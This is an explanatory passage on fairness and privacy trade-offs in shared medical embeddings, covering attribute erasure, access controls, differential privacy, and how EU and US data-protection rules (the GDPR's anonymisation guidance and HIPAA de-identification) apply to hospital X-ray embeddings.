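The census results strongly support the argument. Nearly perfect invariance made the model much less accurate and widened the error-rate gap sixfold. The X-ray results are more mixed. Making the two groups' embeddings alike overall halved the error-rate gap with almost no loss in AUROC, consistent with Askari and Golnari's findings. But the groups then differed more in how reliable their positive predictions and predicted risks were.

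The fairness gained from overall invariance can also disappear when the data change. When models trained on data with equal rates of positive cases were tested on data with unequal rates, the gap between groups in the share of people flagged rose from 0.02 to 0.19. With embeddings that were alike within each label, the error-rate gap stayed small (0.05 and 0.03). A hospital whose mix of patients changes over the years could therefore see the gap in the share of people flagged widen without any change to the model.

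Many earlier studies found benefits from removing demographic information. Parikh and colleagues answer that those methods probably did not remove all of it, and that partial removal helps by discouraging the model from relying on demographics more than it needs to. The X-ray results fit this explanation, since a probe could still identify the group with an AUROC of 0.62. But accepting that partial removal helps is a large concession, because a developer who wants smaller error-rate gaps may not care why it helps. Both papers accept that reducing unnecessarily strong encoding can be useful, so the dispute is mostly about whether to aim for complete removal.

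Another possible reply is that a recorded difference in disease rates may be an error, for instance because doctors have underdiagnosed one group, and that equal rates of positive predictions might then be closer to the truth. Petersen and colleagues suggest that when differences come only from how the data were collected, developers could balance the training data instead. Their objection about severity would still apply.

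The argument is strongest against removing everything that distinguishes the groups, and weaker against removing only the differences among people with the same diagnosis. TC-LEACE, the eraser that protects an attribute within each diagnosis, is a linear method for this narrower removal. Kim and colleagues, and Askari and Golnari, removed attributes across the whole population, so their experiments do not show whether the narrower removal would reduce gaps in error rates without the harm to patients over 80.

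## Limits on sharing embeddings and their status in data protection law

Erasing an attribute can damage the embeddings, and an attacker with a nonlinear model may still recover it. A hospital can instead leave the attribute in place and restrict who can read it. The options range from withholding the embeddings to adding random noise, and each stops some attacks but not others. These options also affect the hospital's legal position, because European law depends partly on what the holder of the data can realistically do with it.

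### Withholding the embeddings

The hospital could run the collapsed-lung detector itself and release only the results. A recipient without the embeddings can't probe them, match them to another scan or rebuild an image from them. A yes or no reveals little about chest tubes beyond what the diagnosis implies, but numerical scores can reveal more. In the X-ray experiment by He and colleagues, a detector's scores predicted chest tubes better than a perfect diagnosis would have, so releasing only the yes or no is safer.

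The main drawback of withholding embeddings is that a team interested in fractures can't build anything from a list of lung results. Withholding them also doesn't stop membership inference, since some attacks need only a model's predictions.

A watch or phone can likewise compute both the embedding and the result itself, then delete the embedding. This protects users if someone breaks into the company's servers, and it keeps the embeddings from the company's own analysts. But the device needs enough memory and battery power to run the encoder, and the company loses the pooled data it would use to improve its models. Running only the first layers on the device and sending on the intermediate vectors protects users much less, as the attack by Lyu and colleagues on split language models showed.

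### Access agreements and disguised search

If outside teams need the embeddings, the hospital can make them sign an agreement not to probe for other attributes or try to identify patients. It can also keep the embeddings on its own servers, where approved researchers can train classifiers but can't copy the data. An agreement deters recipients who have something to lose, and a ban on copying makes leaks less likely. But an approved researcher can still run a probe unless somebody checks their code. The hospital has to pay for vetting and monitoring, and researchers wait longer for access.

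Encryption protects a stolen file if the thief doesn't have the key, but an ordinary vector database has to compare unencrypted embeddings to run a search. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted embeddings, so the company that hosts the database never sees the unencrypted values, but it makes searches much slower.

Disguising the embeddings takes fewer resources. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier attempts. One multiplies every embedding by a secret number, but an attacker can undo this by rescaling each embedding to length 1. The other adds noise, which has to be very small for the search to keep working well.

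Their own method, SHAQ, never stores the document's embedding. A language model writes several questions that the document could answer, and the database stores the embeddings of those questions. A search succeeds if the user's query is close to one of them. When the researchers ran the vec2text reconstruction attack on the stored embeddings, the overlap between the words it recovered and the original text averaged 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.34 when the attacker knew how the defence worked. Search quality was about the same as without protection, but the method requires a language model to process every document and the database to hold several embeddings for each.

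SHAQ protects against reconstruction, but the reported tests don't cover attribute inference. If a stored question is "Which drugs suit a 62-year-old woman with heart failure?", its embedding will probably reveal her sex, age and illness.

### Adding noise to an embedding

Differential privacy limits how much a random procedure's output can depend on one piece of the input. In the local version, the hospital adds noise to each embedding before sharing it. As *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) explains, a noisy procedure M satisfies this definition if, for any two possible inputs x and x′ and any set of outputs O,

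P(M(x) is in O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) is in O)

A smaller ε means more privacy. If half the patients are women, nobody who receives the noisy embedding can guess a patient's sex correctly more than e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of the time. With ε = 1 this limit is 73%, and with ε = 5 it is 99.3%.

This guarantee covers attribute inference and linkage as well as reconstruction, but it applies to every feature of the X-ray, including the useful ones. At ε = 1, if half of the patients had a collapsed lung, a detector using the noisy embeddings couldn't be right more than 73% of the time either.

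A weaker version, metric differential privacy, replaces ε with ε times the distance between the two inputs. It makes similar embeddings hard to tell apart but may leave very different ones easy to distinguish. The embeddings stay more useful, but an attribute is poorly protected if the groups it separates are far apart. With ε = 1 and a distance of 4 between a typical woman's embedding and a typical man's, an attacker could guess sex correctly up to 98% of the time without breaking the guarantee.

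Adding equal noise in every direction can also harm the diagnosis more than it hides the patient's sex. In the earlier example, 512 numbers are each a quarter of a standard deviation higher in women. If one more number indicates collapsed lung, with a difference of two standard deviations between patients with and without the condition, adding noise with twice the standard deviation of the original numbers lowers the AUROC for collapsed lung from 0.92 to 0.74. The AUROC for sex is still 0.96, because a probe that adds up 512 numbers averages out most of the noise.

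The value of ε may also mean little in practice. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) tested methods that rewrite text under local differential privacy, with ε set to 250, 1,000 and 2,500, and measured how well a classifier could infer reviewers' gender. Even at 250, the definition allows one input to be about 10¹⁰⁸ times as likely as another to produce a given output, which is effectively no limit, so any protection at these settings has to be shown by attacking the output. An estimate of ε based on how distinguishable the outputs were better indicated the trade-off between privacy and usefulness than the official value did.

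### Why protecting training records doesn't protect new patients

Developers more often apply differential privacy to training. The two inputs are then whole training datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record:

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

S is any set of possible models, and δ is a small allowance for failure. This guarantee limits membership inference and the reconstruction of training records, but it usually reduces accuracy.

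Training an encoder with differential privacy does not stop anyone from inferring a new patient's sex from her embedding. The guarantee limits how much the encoder's weights depend on any one training record, but not how much her embedding depends on her own X-ray. Differential privacy is also designed to let a model learn general patterns, including the differences between men's and women's X-rays that a probe uses.

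*Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) covers models trained on embeddings from a public encoder and notes that using embeddings doesn't by itself remove the risk to individual training records. Differential privacy is therefore useful to the hospital when an outside team publishes a detector trained on the hospital's patients, but it doesn't protect the embeddings file the team received.

Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes*, developed a version of differential privacy that protects only chosen attributes in the training data and reduces accuracy less than standard differential privacy does. They show that it limits attribute inference. But if a developer protects the recorded sex and treats the X-ray as public, anyone with the X-ray's embedding can presumably still infer the patient's sex.

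### When European law treats data as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous data. The most detailed guidance on the boundary is *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators. The board adopted the draft on 7 July 2026 for a public consultation that was due to close on 30 October, and it does not appear to have published a final version as of early December. In *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, the law firm Sidley expects most of the draft to remain in the final version, judging by earlier guidelines.

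Under the draft, data is personal if it relates to a person whom the holder has identified or could identify by means "reasonably likely to be used". Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, which doesn't require a name. For data to be anonymous, the risk of identification must be insignificant in practice, though not necessarily zero.

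The draft sets out three criteria. The last column of the table is an interpretation of how they apply to the hospital's file, which the draft does not use as an example.

| Criterion | The data passes if | The hospital's X-ray embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | No combination of values is unique to one person | Almost certainly fail, because two patients are very unlikely to share all 768 numbers |
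| No linkage | Nobody can match a record, with high likelihood, to the same person's record elsewhere | May fail if someone has the encoder and another X-ray of the patient |
| No inference | Nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference about a person | Fail if the holder can identify a patient and infer a chest tube |

An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights and interests, relies on the data in question and could not come from general knowledge about the population. One way to test for reliance is to remove the person's record, produce the data again and check whether the inference still works. This test resembles differential privacy, and its result can differ between the hospital's two products. A collapsed-lung detector may work just as well on a patient after the team removes her from its training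 data, but if the hospital removes her row from the embedding file, nobody can use that file to probe her embedding.

To count, an inference must also be reliable enough to let someone single a person out and treat them differently. In the earlier example of a rare illness, only 14% of the flagged patients had it, and it's unclear whether that would be enough.

### What follows when a criterion fails

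Data that passes all three criteria counts as anonymous. Data that fails one isn't automatically personal, but the hospital then has to investigate further. If someone can link a row to another record, for example, the hospital checks whether the linked record contains a name or anything else that identifies the patient. If it does, the row is personal data. If not, the hospital tests the combined record against the three criteria again.

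The hospital can carry out the assessment in two ways. In the simplified approach, it ignores differences between holders and assumes that if a method of identification exists, somebody could use it. Many encoders are public, and other clinics hold named X-rays of some of the same patients, so the hospital would probably conclude that its embeddings are personal data. This is the more cautious approach, and it may treat as personal some data that would legally be anonymous for a particular recipient.

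Under the contextual approach, whether the file is anonymous depends on who holds it. A university team in another country, with no images of these patients and strong controls against leaks, might be able to treat the file as anonymous. A neighbouring clinic that has X-rayed some of the same people probably couldn't. If the hospital put the file online, it would have to consider everyone who might download it, including that clinic. The file also has to be safe for every patient in it, so a method that reliably identifies even one person is a problem.

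The evidence on linkage varies by type of scan. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* concludes that replacing brain scans with embeddings is "insufficient on its own to establish anonymity". Published linkage rates for chest X-rays are lower and disputed, so a hospital would benefit from testing linkage on its own repeated scans.

The EDPB says a contract that forbids recipients from re-identifying people should only supplement technical measures. Such a contract doesn't count as a legal prohibition, because the parties can change or ignore it. The board also warns against assuming that a recipient has no motive to identify anyone.

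The board's position on contracts may be less firm than it looks. In a letter, the board's chair, Talus (2026), commented on proposed measures for anonymising search data that Google must share with rivals. Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* that the board accepted anonymisation backed by contracts in that case. Talus cautions that the same measures might not be enough in other cases, so the hospital shouldn't rely on the letter.

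### Data that only some holders can link to a person

The contextual approach follows a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court held that such data isn't necessarily personal for a recipient who can't trace the codes back to people.

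But when the agency collected people's comments, it still had to tell them who would receive those comments. The Court judged that duty from the point of view of the agency, which could identify everyone. By the same reasoning, a hospital that already plans to share embeddings at the time it collects the X-rays would have to tell patients who will receive them, even if the embeddings are anonymous for those recipients.

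The status of shared embeddings also depends on whether the recipient works independently. In one of the board's examples, a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to a research institute that decides for itself how to use them. Whether the excerpts are personal data for the institute depends on its own ability to identify patients. If a cloud company runs a vector database on the hospital's behalf, however, the embeddings are personal data for the company because they are personal data for the hospital, even if the company couldn't identify anyone by itself.

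The law may change. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the European Commission proposed to redefine personal data so that the GDPR would no longer cover pseudonymised data. In October 2026, the member states agreed to keep the current definition and add new rules on pseudonymisation. They will negotiate with the European Parliament after it adopts its own position, which it expects to do in February.

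### Inferred health data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The categories include health, racial or ethnic origin and sexual orientation, but not sex or age.

In case C-184/20 (2022), the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required some people to declare their interests, including the name of a spouse or partner. The ethics commission published declarations online. A partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation, and the Court held that publishing data that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact falls under Article 9.

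If the X-ray file is personal data, it is health data regardless of the judgment, because it contains a diagnosis. The judgment matters more for embeddings that don't look medical. A company might store pulse embeddings only to estimate fitness, but Apple's researchers could predict from such embeddings who took antidepressants, which may bring them under Article 9. However, a partner's name is far stronger evidence than a probe's prediction, and it's unclear how accurate an inference has to be for Article 9 to apply.

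The Court has also held that if sensitive and ordinary data are mixed and can't be processed separately, the whole set counts as sensitive. An embedding is arguably such a mixture, because health information is usually spread over many of its numbers.

### Comparison with US rules

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers most hospitals and health insurers, but usually not companies that sell watches or beds directly to consumers. It stops applying to a hospital's data once the hospital has de-identified it. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes the purpose of de-identification as legal rather than technical.

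HIPAA allows two methods of de-identification. Under "safe harbor", the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, record numbers and most dates, and must not know of a way to identify patients from the rest. The list does not mention embeddings, but it includes biometric identifiers and any other unique identifying characteristic, which might cover embeddings that are easy to link. Under "expert determination", a specialist certifies that the risk of identification by an expected recipient is very small. This second method is closer to the European contextual approach, and a linkage test on the hospital's own scans would be useful evidence for the specialist.

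### Bias audits and restricted labels

An audit for racial bias needs each patient's race, which Article 9 restricts. Race inferred with a probe is probably sensitive data too, and the probe's mistakes would make the audit less accurate.

The EU's AI Act contains an exception for this purpose, which the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote in July 2026. The old exception, Article 10(5), covered only providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. The new Article 4a also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems and models. These added groups may use the exception only if the suspected bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The exception doesn't oblige them to look for bias.

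Anyone who relies on the exception must show that using the sensitive data is strictly necessary and that other data, such as synthetic or anonymous data, wouldn't work. They must also secure the data, restrict and document access, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

These conditions make it hard to audit systems built on shared embeddings. The outside team trains the detector, but the hospital has the race labels, and this exception doesn't allow it to share them. If the hospital uses the detector, it can now run the audit itself and report the error rates to the team. The deletion rule also makes it harder to repeat an audit after the mix of patients changes.

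Erasure has a similar problem, because LEACE and related methods need labels for the attribute they remove. If the hospital removes race only to protect privacy, not to correct a bias, the exception may not apply, and the hospital would need another legal basis for using the labels.

### When fairness makes privacy worse

Privacy and fairness can also conflict inside a model. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, Chang and Shokri (2020) trained small neural networks with and without a constraint that makes error rates similar between groups. In their synthetic data, the group with the worst accuracy made up about 2% of the 2,500 records. The constraint raised accuracy on this group's training records from 50.1% to 78.8%.

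The constraint also made those records easier to detect. A membership attack on the group was right 61.8% of the time without the constraint and 69.2% with it, while results for the other groups changed by less than one percentage point. For one record, the attack's success rose from 63% to 93%. The network probably met the constraint by memorising the group's examples, because it had too few to learn a general rule. The error gap fell from 0.373 to 0.001 on the training data, but only from 0.430 to 0.275 on new data. The attack was close to a worst case, since the researchers chose its thresholds using the true membership of each record.

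Privacy measures can also harm fairness. Chang and Shokri cite earlier work in which training with differential privacy reduced accuracy more for underrepresented groups. A hospital that asks outside teams to use differential privacy should therefore recheck the error rates for each group.

Other ways of narrowing a gap may not carry the same privacy risk. In Askari and Golnari's tests, removing age, sex and race from X-ray embeddings narrowed the age gap in missed disease and barely changed the membership risk. Setting a separate threshold for each group leaves the model's scores unchanged, so it shouldn't make the model memorise anyone, but the hospital would need to know each patient's group to apply the right threshold.
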